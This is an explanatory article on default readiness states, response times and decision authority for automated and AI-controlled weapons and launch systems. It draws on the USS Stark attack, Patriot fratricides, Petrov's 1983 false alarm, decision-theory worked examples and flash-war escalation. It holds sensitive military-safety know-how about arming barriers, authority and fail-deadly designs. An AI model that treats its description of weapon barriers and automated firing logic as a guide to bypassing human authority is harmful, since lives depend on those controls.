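# Default readiness states and response times for AI-controlled weapons and launch systems

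## What a weapon's readiness state is and why speed and safety conflict

A weapon's readiness state is defined by the steps that a person or machine must still take before the waiting weapon can fire. Its response time is the time between the first detection of a threat and the weapon's effect on it. The owners of a computer-controlled weapon have to decide most of this in advance, because computers are often used when nobody will have time to give the weapon instructions. A weapon with fewer steps left before firing is faster but also easier to set off by mistake.

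For example, the captain of a US warship chooses a mode for the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, before knowing what will approach the ship. The gun can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The Navy built it to respond faster than a person can, according to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025). In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires on incoming objects unless a person stops it. In manual mode, it tracks them and sounds an alarm, but a person has to fire it.

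On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. About two minutes passed between the first launch and the first hit. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the ship never fired a weapon. Three days later, Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel said the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile exploded. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended the captain, arguing that friendly aircraft were common in the area and that leaving the gun on automatic would have been a dereliction.

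The investigators, whose report the U.S. Navy (2018) has released, found that the Phalanx was in "stand-by" for the whole attack, a step further from firing than manual. That would explain why the gun reportedly sounded no alarms, which an official had told the Los Angeles Times in the first weeks it should have done even in manual (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). The gun's operator had left the control room, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear field of fire. The investigators concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. So an automatic setting might not have saved the Stark by itself, but Brindel had a real reason for avoiding it.

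In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile about 1.6 kilometres away that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. Tollast (2024), *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, estimates that Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which would have left the ship five or six seconds. Before the missile got that close, someone had to choose the setting that let the gun fire.

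### Four readiness states

Armed forces have no common vocabulary for readiness, but four terms cover most of the ground.

| State | Condition of the weapon | What must still happen before it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Something physically blocks firing | Someone removes the block, then every step below |
| Standby | It has power but cannot launch | Someone brings it into an operating mode or connects the launcher |
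| Ready | It can launch on command | A valid command arrives and removes the last barrier |
| Armed | The last barrier is gone | Only the trigger signal |

A Phalanx in automatic mode is armed, and its computer holds the trigger.

Several kinds of barrier separate these states. The simplest is power. A gun whose electronics are off cannot track anything, and starting them takes time. On the Stark, an officer was still initialising the weapons console after the first Exocet had left the aircraft. Another barrier is the connection, the cable or data link that carries a firing signal to the launcher. When it is disconnected, even a malfunctioning computer upstream cannot fire the weapon. A mechanical block is a pin, shutter or switch that has to move. A code is a signal pattern without which the weapon will not respond. The last barrier is human consent, an order or a keypress from a person.

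Designers can combine several safeguards in one weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, an official account of how the country keeps its nuclear weapons safe, describes warheads with a physical barrier around the firing components and two independent switches that let a signal through it. One switch responds only to a pattern that signifies human intent. The warhead cannot store that pattern, so a person has to enter it.

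Some barriers take much longer to remove than others. An operator who already holds a code can enter it quickly, but a block that somebody has to walk to takes longer. The Stark also carried launchers for chaff, the clouds of reflective strips that lure a radar-guided missile off course, and a crewman had to leave the control room to arm them. U.S. Navy investigators estimated the job at about 45 seconds, more than a third of the time the missile was in the air, and the crewman started late.

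Soldiers often define readiness by how soon a weapon must be able to fire. *FM 3-01.44*, the U.S. Army's 2022 manual for short-range air defence, has five numbered states of readiness. State 1 is for crews that are firing or expect to fire at any moment, and state 5 is for crews that are resting, relocating or doing maintenance. States 2 to 4 each allow a period for preparation, usually measured in minutes, that varies by weapon. Commanders raise and lower the state as the threat changes, so the practical question is usually which state a weapon should return to when there is no particular threat.

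A weapon system also has parts besides its launcher, and each has its own readiness state. On the night of the attack, the Stark's air-search radar was working, but one of its two fire-control radars and its gun were on standby. The chaff launchers were unarmed, and the seat of the officer who controls the weapons was empty until the last minutes. The ship could respond no faster than the slowest part it needed. The crew also disagreed about the ship's readiness. Brindel thought it was at condition III yellow, while the officer in charge of fighting the ship thought it was at III white. In the US forces' colour code for air attack, yellow means "probable" and white means "improbable".

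Weapons in a group do not all need to be in the same readiness state. The Army manual advises commanders to place weapons so that each can cover its neighbours, including those at a lower state of readiness. One battery at the highest state can then protect several slower, safer ones while they prepare to fire.

### Who may decide to fire

A weapon's readiness state describes what it can do next. It is set separately from decision authority, which determines who or what may order the weapon to act. People often confuse the two, partly because a switch labeled "automatic" seems to cover both.

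A missile launcher can be armed while a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each shot. The launcher can then fire as soon as that person approves, but the computer cannot decide to fire. A battery can also run its engagement software in automatic mode, with full permission to fire at anything that meets its criteria, while the launchers are on standby. The permission has no effect until the launchers are armed, which becomes dangerous if someone arms them for an unrelated reason and forgets that the software has permission to fire.

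Besides being in the loop, a human can be on the loop, where the weapon acts unless a person stops it, or out of the loop, where nobody can intervene in time. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are defensive. People supervise these weapons, which are intended to fire by themselves only when the engagement is too short for a human to respond.

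If an engagement is too short for a person to respond, it is generally too short for a person to veto. A supervisor watching a Phalanx with six seconds left is formally "on the loop", meaning able to intervene, but in practice has too little time to stop that shot. The supervisor has more influence earlier, when deciding whether to turn the automatic mode on, or to turn it off because the radar picture looks wrong.

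The label can also change during a single attack, because a pilot can be in the loop when a missile is launched but out of it when the missile hits. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, gave Schneider an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot launches a missile at a place where there should be an enemy radar. Some distance out, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, and nobody can check whether that radar is on the roof of a hospital.

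Air-defence crews had to deal with a version of this problem long before computers could fire anything, because a distant headquarters cannot approve every shot either. Under what the Army manual calls centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. Under decentralized control it watches and steps in by exception. "Autonomous" control begins when a unit has lost all communications and has to act on the last rules it received. The three modes line up closely with in, on and out of the loop, with a human crew where the machine would be. (In this manual, then, an autonomous unit is one with a broken radio, which is worth knowing when the word turns up in military documents.)

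### Hold, tight and free

Headquarters also needs a way to say in advance what a crew should do about an aircraft nobody can identify. US forces use three standing orders for this, which they call weapons control statuses. U.S. Army doctrine gives them as follows:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules. This is the normal status.
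- Weapons free: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The only difference between tight and free is that a weapon under free shoots at unidentified targets, while a weapon under tight holds fire. A lost airliner that hasn't been identified would therefore survive under tight but might be shot down under free, even if the weapon, its readiness state and its radar picture were the same.

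The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) treats these orders separately from the colour-coded warnings, which describe how likely an attack is, and from fire control orders, which each apply to a single engagement. Two of the fire control orders stop firing. "Cease fire" halts the firing sequence but lets missiles already in the air continue to the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency version and requires crews to prevent missiles in flight from intercepting, if the technology allows. A human on the loop intervenes through these two orders, but "hold fire" can stop a missile in flight only if the missile was built to accept the command.

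The Blaze's June 2026 opinion piece *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* proposes governing autonomous weapons with the same three statuses. A machine hunting warships in the Taiwan Strait, where civilian traffic would be thin, could operate under tight or free, while the same machine in central Tehran would operate under hold, with a person authorising each attack. The scheme is attractive because commanders already know the orders and because it ties a machine's freedom to how hard it is to tell targets apart in its surroundings.

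An order of "weapons tight" protects people only as well as the system identifies targets. A machine that confidently labels fishing boats as hostile will sink them without breaking the order. Even "weapons hold" permits self-defence. That exception has a fairly clear meaning for a crew, whose lives are at stake, but somebody has to decide whether an unmanned boat has anything to defend. A broad interpretation of self-defence would make weapons hold much less restrictive.

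A Phalanx in automatic mode has its own built-in status, under which it fires at anything that matches its programmed description of a threat unless someone intervenes. Brindel's worry about low-flying aircraft was that this description might be broad enough to include them.

### The always/never requirement and four ways to fail

Designers of nuclear weapons require that a weapon always work when the proper authority orders it to, and never otherwise. In the U.S. Department of Defense's version, the weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. The same requirement applies to a ship's gun or an armed drone, though the authority is different and the stakes are lower.

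The two halves call for different engineering. Reliability, the "always" half, is the probability that the weapon performs as designed. Safety concerns what happens when things break. One component of US warheads has both jobs at once: a weak link, which has to function for the warhead to detonate and which is also there to fail early in a fire or a crash, leaving the warhead dead. Every such part makes an accident less likely and adds one more thing that must work on the day of a real order. (The department attaches numbers to the "never" half, down to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime for some conditions.)

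Speed and safety do not always conflict. A lock that opens within milliseconds of receiving the right signal adds almost no delay, and money and good design can shorten many other steps. The conflict is harder to remove when waiting would give the crew more information. A crew that waits thirty seconds longer may see the aircraft turn away or hear its pilot answer the radio, and a better launcher would not provide that evidence any sooner.

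Four different failures hide behind the phrase "speed versus safety", and they need different remedies.

The Stark acted too late. In this kind of failure, the threat is real and the weapon could have stopped it, but the steps needed to use it take longer than the time available. A higher readiness state helps, as do better sensors, a crew at its stations, and giving the machine more authority.

Accidental activation is unintended arming or firing caused by a fault, a handling error or a misunderstood command. Keeping several barriers in place can prevent a single mistake from activating the weapon. The risk grows with every hour the weapon spends armed, whether or not an enemy is present.

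Unauthorised activation occurs when a person or machine intends to fire a weapon but lacks the authority to order it. Insulation and shutters do little to stop someone who knows how to open them. Codes work better, as do rules that require two people to act together. An AI agent that has access to a launch system and misreads an instruction could cause either an unauthorised activation or an accident, depending on whether one thinks the agent meant to fire.

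The last failure is a deliberate response to a false warning of attack. Every component works: the person giving the order has the authority to do so, the codes are valid, and the barriers open as they should. A gun in automatic mode that misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile fails in much the same way, except that people made the decision earlier, when they switched it on. Read literally, the always/never requirement does not count a nuclear launch on a false warning as a failure, because the president authorised it. Locks cannot prevent an authorised launch, so the only protection against this failure is better evidence or time to wait for it.

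Adding barriers and adding time protect against different failures. A weapon with excellent locks and a ten-second decision window is well protected against accidents and intruders but poorly protected against a bad radar track.

### What "AI-controlled" covers

There is no settled definition of an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* also notes. Boulanin and Verbruggen offer a workable definition of autonomy itself as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with the environment. That definition covers a lot of old equipment. Horowitz counts roughly 40 militaries that have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, nearly always with fixed, deterministic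 software. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

How a controller makes its decisions matters most for readiness. At one end of the range are controllers that follow fixed rules, which engineers wrote and other engineers can read. Phalanx works this way, and so mostly does Patriot, the US missile system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Israel's Iron Dome, another example, calculates where an incoming rocket will land and can recommend not intercepting it if nothing of value is there.

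Trained models, whose behaviour comes from examples, are at the other end. Some classify sensor data. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen described machine learning in weapons as experimental because of basic problems with predicting its behaviour. But according to Transformer, Ukrainian forces now use an AI-powered drone, the Bumblebee, that carries out an attack by itself once a person has picked the target. Other models advise commanders but don't fire weapons. In Schneider's summary, Horowitz thinks the real risk is less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. An advisory model has no readiness state of its own, but it can give a false alarm to someone with valid launch codes.

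Written rules and trained models differ most clearly in how they handle an input that nobody has tested. Suppose a gun's rule is to fire on anything that approaches the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height. Even if the rule is a bad one, the crew can work out beforehand whether the gun would fire on any given aircraft, including one they have never encountered. Brindel, for example, could name the likely victims of automatic mode before any incident occurred.

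No such calculation is possible for a trained classifier. Training sets its boundary between "missile" and "airliner" by fitting millions of numbers to examples, so nobody has written that boundary down as a rule. Testers can measure how often the classifier is right on inputs like the ones they have, but the score is weak evidence of how it will handle different inputs, where it may give a wrong answer with high confidence. War produces many such inputs, including damaged aircraft, odd weather and enemy decoys designed to fool the classifier.

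Mistakes are easier to predict in a system of written rules than in a trained model, but the difference is one of degree. Large rule-based systems have interactions that their own engineers fail to foresee, and a good classifier may make far fewer mistakes overall than a crude rule based on speed and height. Still, a careful operator can often see where written rules will be dangerous, such as near a civilian air corridor, and lower the weapon's readiness there. The operator of a trained model may not know which cases are dangerous, so more of the protection has to come from outside the model, through barriers it cannot open and time for a person to check.

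No state is publicly known to have given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In US warheads, a person must still manually provide the signal of human intent.

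## What decision theory says about how fast to act and how ready to be

A person can check a computer's choice of target only if there is time to do it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, helps to work out how much time there is and how to use it. Its inputs include how often a particular weapon will go off by mistake and how often a particular enemy will attack, and nobody has good figures for either. The numbers in the worked examples are therefore illustrative and mostly show which inputs matter.

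### How much time there is to decide

Decision slack is the time left for checking, deciding and arming. It equals the time between detection and impact, minus the time the sensors need to track the threat and the time the interceptor needs to reach it.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away. The radar needs 8 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the ship's interceptor needs 12 seconds to fly out.

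| Missile speed | Detection to impact | Tracking and interceptor flight | Decision slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 83 seconds | 20 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 900 metres a second | 28 seconds | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |

The second missile is three times as fast but leaves only an eighth of the slack, because tracking and interceptor flight take 20 seconds either way. (Both figures are slightly generous, since the ship has to hit the missile some distance away.)

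Every barrier to firing must be removed within the slack. Arming the Stark's chaff launchers, which investigators estimated would take 45 seconds, would fit into 63 seconds of slack but not into 8. Against the faster missile, a radar with 10 kilometres more range would add 11 seconds and more than double the slack, while a computer that halved the tracking time would add only 4 seconds. An owner who wants a person to check each shot may therefore do better to buy longer-range sensors than faster software.

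In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a US Naval Postgraduate School project, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided an air-defence engagement into 17 steps, from collecting data to authorising a second shot. They modelled a drone that left 58.7 minutes between detection and impact, a missile that left 9.72 minutes and another that left 1.5. If the steps share the time equally, each gets about three and a half minutes for the drone, 34 seconds for the first missile and five seconds for the second. The team assumed the same speed for both missiles, so the first left more time because defenders could start tracking it from farther away.

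For the 9.72-minute case, the team automated each step according to its risk, on a scale from 1 to 10. Computers could collect data on their own. For the two riskiest steps, checking for friendly forces nearby and choosing how to attack, the computer would offer options and a person would decide. With only 1.5 minutes, the team fully automated all 17 steps regardless of risk, including those two.

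Allowing more time for a decision can also make missile defense harder. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) examines proposals for satellites that would ram long-range missiles during the boost phase, while the missiles' engines are still burning. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) says this phase lasts three to five minutes, after which the missile coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Defenders have more time while the missile is coasting, but by then it may have released decoys.

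Wright assumes a boost phase of 180 seconds. Warning satellites take about 30 seconds to detect the launch and another 15 to calculate where to aim, so an interceptor could leave after 45 seconds at the earliest. It must hit at least 5 seconds before the missile's engines burn out. That leaves 130 seconds of flight if the interceptor launches immediately, or 100 if the defenders take 30 seconds to decide. In an evenly spaced constellation of 2,000 satellites, that 30-second delay raises the mass of each satellite from 855 to 2,490 kilograms, because the interceptor needs far more fuel to cover the same distance in less time.

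More satellites would also help, since each would have less distance to cover. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, estimates that a system with 30 seconds to assess each launch would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend the continental United States against a single missile. Lamb warns that such short decision times raise the risk of firing by mistake, but allowing more time would take substantially more interceptors.

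Firing after 45 seconds would be unwise even if it saved money. By then the missile has travelled less than 10 kilometres in height or distance since detection, which reveals little about where it is going. After 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 kilometres and burned out its first stage, which helps to identify its type. A computer can interpret a flight path faster than a person can, but only once the missile has flown far enough to provide the data. Booz Allen Hamilton, which has a design for such a system, appeared to argue that AI tracking would allow it to fire very early, but Wright doubts this would be effective.

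A national leader has more time to decide than a ship's crew, but the decision is much harder. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a US president might have as little as 20 minutes between hearing of a nuclear attack and the first detonation, or about 10 if the warheads travelled through orbit.

### When the evidence is good enough to fire

Suppose a crew can wait no longer and must either fire or hold. Let p be the probability that the object on the radar is a real attack. L_miss is the loss if the crew lets a real attack through, and L_false is the loss if it fires at something harmless.

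Firing does harm only if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L_false. Holding does harm only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × L_miss. Firing is the better choice when p × L_miss is larger than (1 − p) × L_false. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the crew should fire:

p* = L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a mistaken shot would be as bad as letting an attack through, the crew should fire when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If letting an attack through would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. If a mistaken shot would be 99 times as bad, it rises to 99%. Commanders make a rough version of this adjustment when they change the standing order from "weapons tight" to "weapons free". A mistaken shot over an empty sea may waste only ammunition, while one near an airliner's route could kill hundreds of people.

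The formula assumes that firing always stops a real attack. If the interceptor works only half the time, firing prevents half of L_miss on average, and when the two losses are equal, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. Using a less reliable weapon therefore requires stronger evidence that the attack is real.

The threshold also rests on the assumption that the crew has to choose now. If there is still time, the crew can wait, and it loses nothing by waiting as long as a later shot would be just as good. Waiting may bring evidence that changes the decision. Eventually the danger of acting too late outweighs the value of learning more, and the threshold applies only from that point. A crew that wants time for a second shot in case the first misses will reach that point sooner.

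The hardest part is estimating p, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In ten million days there would be 1,000 attacks, 990 of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms. So even with this very good sensor, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is 990 in 10,990, or about 9%.

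Suppose a second sensor is just as good and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so two alarms would mean about a 99% chance of attack. With equal losses, the chance of attack would be far below the threshold after one alarm and well above it after two.

That gain disappears if a single cause, such as an unusual reflection or a bug in shared software, can fool both sensors at once.

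| Share of the first sensor's false alarms with a cause that also fools the second | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| All | 9% |

If only one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, the second alarm brings the crew to about even odds instead of near certainty. Designers may have trouble finding out which row applies to their system, because a shared cause might appear only once in several years. Two screens that show data from the same radar count as one sensor. Two AI models trained on the same examples may be nearly as bad, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

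The credibility of an alarm also depends on what it reports. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because a US first strike with only five missiles made no sense (Scharre 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, so five reported launches were no better evidence of an attack than one.

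A simple calculation supports Petrov's reasoning. Suppose 1 in 100 real first strikes would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five missiles would then cut the chance of an attack from 9% to about 0.2%. Petrov could make this adjustment only because he knew something about nuclear strategy, which the satellites did not measure.

The same alarm also implies a higher chance of attack during a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, a single alarm from the first sensor raises it to about 91%. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the decision depend heavily on somebody's sense of how tense things are. If that person overestimates the danger, a false alarm that would have looked weak last week will look convincing.

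A crew also can't use an AI classifier's confidence score as p. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labeled patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Those networks are long out of date, but even a more accurate classifier's score partly reflects how common each type of object was in its training examples, and real attacks will probably be much rarer in service than in those examples.

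Enemy targets are rare compared with friendly aircraft, which helps to explain why good air defences sometimes have a poor record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board noted that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. So mistakes that are very rare per aircraft can still make up almost a fifth of all engagements.

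### Which readiness state to hold while waiting

A weapon's owner must choose its default readiness state long before any alarm. A higher state is worth holding when it prevents more loss than it causes. The expected loss it prevents each year is the yearly rate of attacks, times the reduction in the chance of responding too late, times the loss from a late response. The expected loss it causes is the number of extra accidents per year times the loss from each accident.

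Suppose a weapon in the safe state has a 1 in a million chance of an accident each year but would always respond too late to stop an attack. In the ready state, its chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, and it would be too late only half the time. If an accident and a late response are equally bad, readiness causes about one extra loss every 1,000 years and prevents half a loss per attack, on average. Readiness therefore reduces total expected losses only if attacks come more often than about once in 500 years.

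A daily attack risk of 1 in 10,000, as in the sensor example, means about one attack in 27 years, so readiness would easily be worthwhile. If an accident does ten times as much harm as being late, the break-even point moves to one attack in 50 years. If the owner keeps 100 weapons ready when one would be enough, the other 99 add accidents but no protection, and the break-even point moves to one attack in five years. This supports the US Army manual's practice of letting one ready battery cover several slower ones.

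The accident rate is difficult to measure. Suppose 300 weapons spend a year in the ready state and none goes off. That record fits an accident rate of 1 in 1,000, but a rate of 1 in 100 would also produce it about 5% of the time, and would move the break-even point from 500 years to 50. Charles Perrow, a sociologist whose theory of "normal accidents" Scharre applies to weapons, argued that accidents are inevitable in the long run in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. The rate is often impossible to predict because the parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee.

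An owner whose estimates might be off by a factor of ten can still use the comparison when one side outweighs the other by much more than that. A ship under missile attack every week should keep its guns ready, and a depot that nobody has attacked in a century should not. For owners between these extremes, an error that large could change the answer.

This simple version also leaves out some effects. A ready weapon can fire on a false alarm that would have passed before anyone could prepare a weapon kept in a safe state, so the owner should count those firings among the accidents, as models of accidental nuclear war do. The attack rate may change with the weapon's state, if a quick response deters an enemy or a threatening posture provokes one.

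Armed forces often avoid choosing between permanent safety and permanent readiness by using graded alert, which keeps weapons at low readiness until there is a warning. If warnings cover ten days a year and come before 90% of attacks, a weapon on graded alert has less than 3% of the accident risk of one that is always ready, but keeps 90% of the benefit. On those numbers, graded alert would be worth having even if attacks came only once in 16,000 years.

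Those numbers hold only if warnings arrive early enough and raising the readiness state is safe, and neither is certain. According to the Stark's captain, the crew was still switching the ship's gun to automatic when the first missile hit. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act on it, and an enemy who knows how long that takes will try to leave less.

Raising a weapon's readiness state can cause an accident. In 2003, a Patriot battery displayed a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The crew brought the battery to ready without understanding that, in automatic mode, this would make it fire. The battery launched a missile, which shot down a friendly F-18 for reasons Army investigators could not explain.

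Accidents may also be more likely on alert days than on quiet ones, because crews are tired and more friendly aircraft are in the air. If the accident rate during those ten days is 20 times the normal rate for a ready weapon, graded alert carries more than half the risk of permanent readiness and loses most of its advantage.

A false alarm can also count twice. Suppose an alarm from one radar leads a commander to arm a battery, and the battery's computer then treats the same radar track as evidence for firing. One error is enough to get through both decisions, even though they look like separate safeguards. The enemy may also see the weapons being readied, conclude that an attack is coming and raise its own readiness, which the first side will read as a second warning.

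### How much harm a failing weapon can do

An owner who cannot estimate how often a weapon will fail can still estimate how bad a failure would be. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing autonomous system can do before a human corrects it. This depends on the weapon's destructiveness, location, speed of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long people take to notice the failure and stop it.

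Suppose a launcher carries 16 missiles and can fire one every 10 seconds. A fault makes it treat friendly aircraft as enemies. If a person must approve each shot, the first mistake may get through, but the operator can refuse the second. If a supervisor needs a minute to recognise the fault and stop the launcher, it may fire six missiles first. If nobody can intervene, it may fire all 16.

Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has already chosen. Harpy, an Israeli weapon, can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds over a wide area. If both had a fault that made them mistake civilian equipment for enemy radars, Harpy would have much more time and space than HARM in which to find a wrong target. Each has only one warhead, so it could make the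 mistake only once, but a drone that searched like Harpy and carried several missiles could make it repeatedly.

Correcting a failure may take much longer than pressing a stop button, because people first have to understand what is wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a string of faults and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find one wrongly closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that had stuck open. Indicators that should have revealed the problem were broken or out of sight. An operator who sees a missile battery fire may also have no quick way to know that the target was friendly.

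Identical software creates a larger problem because one flaw can make every weapon fail at once. Suppose 100 weapons each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, one weapon will fail about every ten days, and two will rarely fail together. If all the failures come from the same flaw, all 100 weapons will fail together about once every 1,000 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the consequences differ. A force can investigate the tragic loss of a single aircraft, but 100 simultaneous attacks on the wrong targets could start or lose a war.

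Scharre argues that people offer some protection against this, because thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This is generally true, but people who share a doctrine, a training course and a radar picture can also make the same mistake. Human variety helps most when people have different information and enough time to disagree.

Even when nobody knows a weapon's failure rate, its owner can reduce its damage potential by loading fewer missiles, limiting the area it may search, or running different software on different batteries. The owner can also decide in advance what the weapon does if it loses contact with its controllers. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets that people have already approved, "fail-dangerous" if it may also defend itself, and "fail-deadly" if it may go on choosing new targets. A fail-deadly weapon remains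 useful when an enemy jams its owner's communications, but it also keeps firing when the lost contact is part of a malfunction.

The people who supervise today's automatic defences can usually walk up to the weapon and disable it, since they are on the same ship or base. A remote supervisor has to rely on software that may have failed or been hacked.

### When two automated systems react to each other

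If both sides have automated systems, each system's response may set off the other. Suppose each attack by either side leads on average to 1.2 attacks by the other. The number of attacks then grows by a factor of 1.44 each time both sides respond, and by a factor of about 38 over ten such exchanges. If an exchange takes two seconds, that growth takes 20 seconds. If each attack leads on average to only 0.8 attacks in reply, the number shrinks by about a third with every exchange and the fighting dies out.

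Neither side can learn which of these will happen by testing its own system, because the result depends on both systems and rivals keep their software secret. Scharre warned of such a "flash war", a name that comes from the stock market, in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell more than 9% in about five minutes, in what traders called the flash crash. Regulators found that a trading program had completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and that high-speed programs had reacted to the sale and to one another. Others dispute the cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market using similar programs. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded much as they had on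 the previous three days.

If that study is right, programs that had behaved normally all week were present when the market collapsed. By analogy, normal behaviour in testing would be weak evidence that a weapon will behave well against an unfamiliar opponent.

An automatic pause helped end the fall. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate's banking committee that software at the CME exchange stopped trading in a major share-index contract for five seconds. When trading resumed at 1,056.75, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The stop had to be automatic. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) counted 18,520 sudden price crashes and spikes, more than one per trading day on average. The crashes lasted less than 650 milliseconds, too short a time for a person to step in.

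Regulators then extended these pauses, or "circuit breakers", to individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for at least five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which advised the two main US market regulators, supported the idea but warned that one mistaken trade could trigger a pause and block trading even after willing buyers had returned. The committee also noted that the five-second stop had worked but might be too short if real news had caused the fall, because some firms had shut down their programs until senior staff could review them. It suggested a second, longer pause for such cases.

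Several writers want something similar for weapons, and one version is to have a person step in between engagements. The US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks off areas around friendly aircraft where it will not fire, but a person still has to approve each target. Scharre compares that person to a circuit breaker, because the need for approval keeps one wrong shot from automatically leading to another. This works without the enemy's cooperation, but only when there is enough time for the approval.

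A more ambitious version would stop both sides. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose an "escalation metric" that might combine the number of combatants and fronts with the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, software required by treaty would pause or reduce offensive operations by every autonomous weapon and every AI system that advises commanders. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

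An enemy need not honour the pause. A stock exchange can stop every trader because it runs the market, but in war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A side that keeps firing after the other stops gains an advantage, so each has a reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat. Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that a pause could favour an aggressor who stays just below the threshold that triggers it, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. An enemy might also trigger the pause deliberately, much as a single bad trade could halt trading in a share.

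A five-second pause would be of little use to two governments trying to find out whether they are at war. It worked on the exchange because other programs were ready to buy, but governments would need longer to check the evidence and telephone each other. The longer the pause, the more it harms a side that really is under attack.

In the example above, one side can still end the fighting alone by halving its response from 1.2 attacks to 0.6. Each full exchange then multiplies the fighting by 0.72, so it dies out even if the enemy changes nothing. The side could do this by capping how many times its weapons may retaliate before a person approves more. It would not need to restrict guns that only shoot down incoming missiles, since destroying a missile in flight does no new harm to the enemy. Under the cap, the side would have to absorb some attacks without a full reply. The cap also ends the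 fighting only if the enemy's system is reacting, because an enemy who planned the attack will carry on.

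## How weapons and rockets are engineered to stay safe until ordered to act

The less likely a weapon is to go off by mistake, the safer it is to keep ready, so engineers can ease the trade-off between speed and safety by lowering the accident rate. They usually design the weapon to stay safe if nobody acts, and to arm only under conditions that an accident is very unlikely to reproduce. This protects well against fires, crashes and stray voltages, but much less against a controller that has permission to fire.

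### Keeping the wrong energy out of a nuclear warhead

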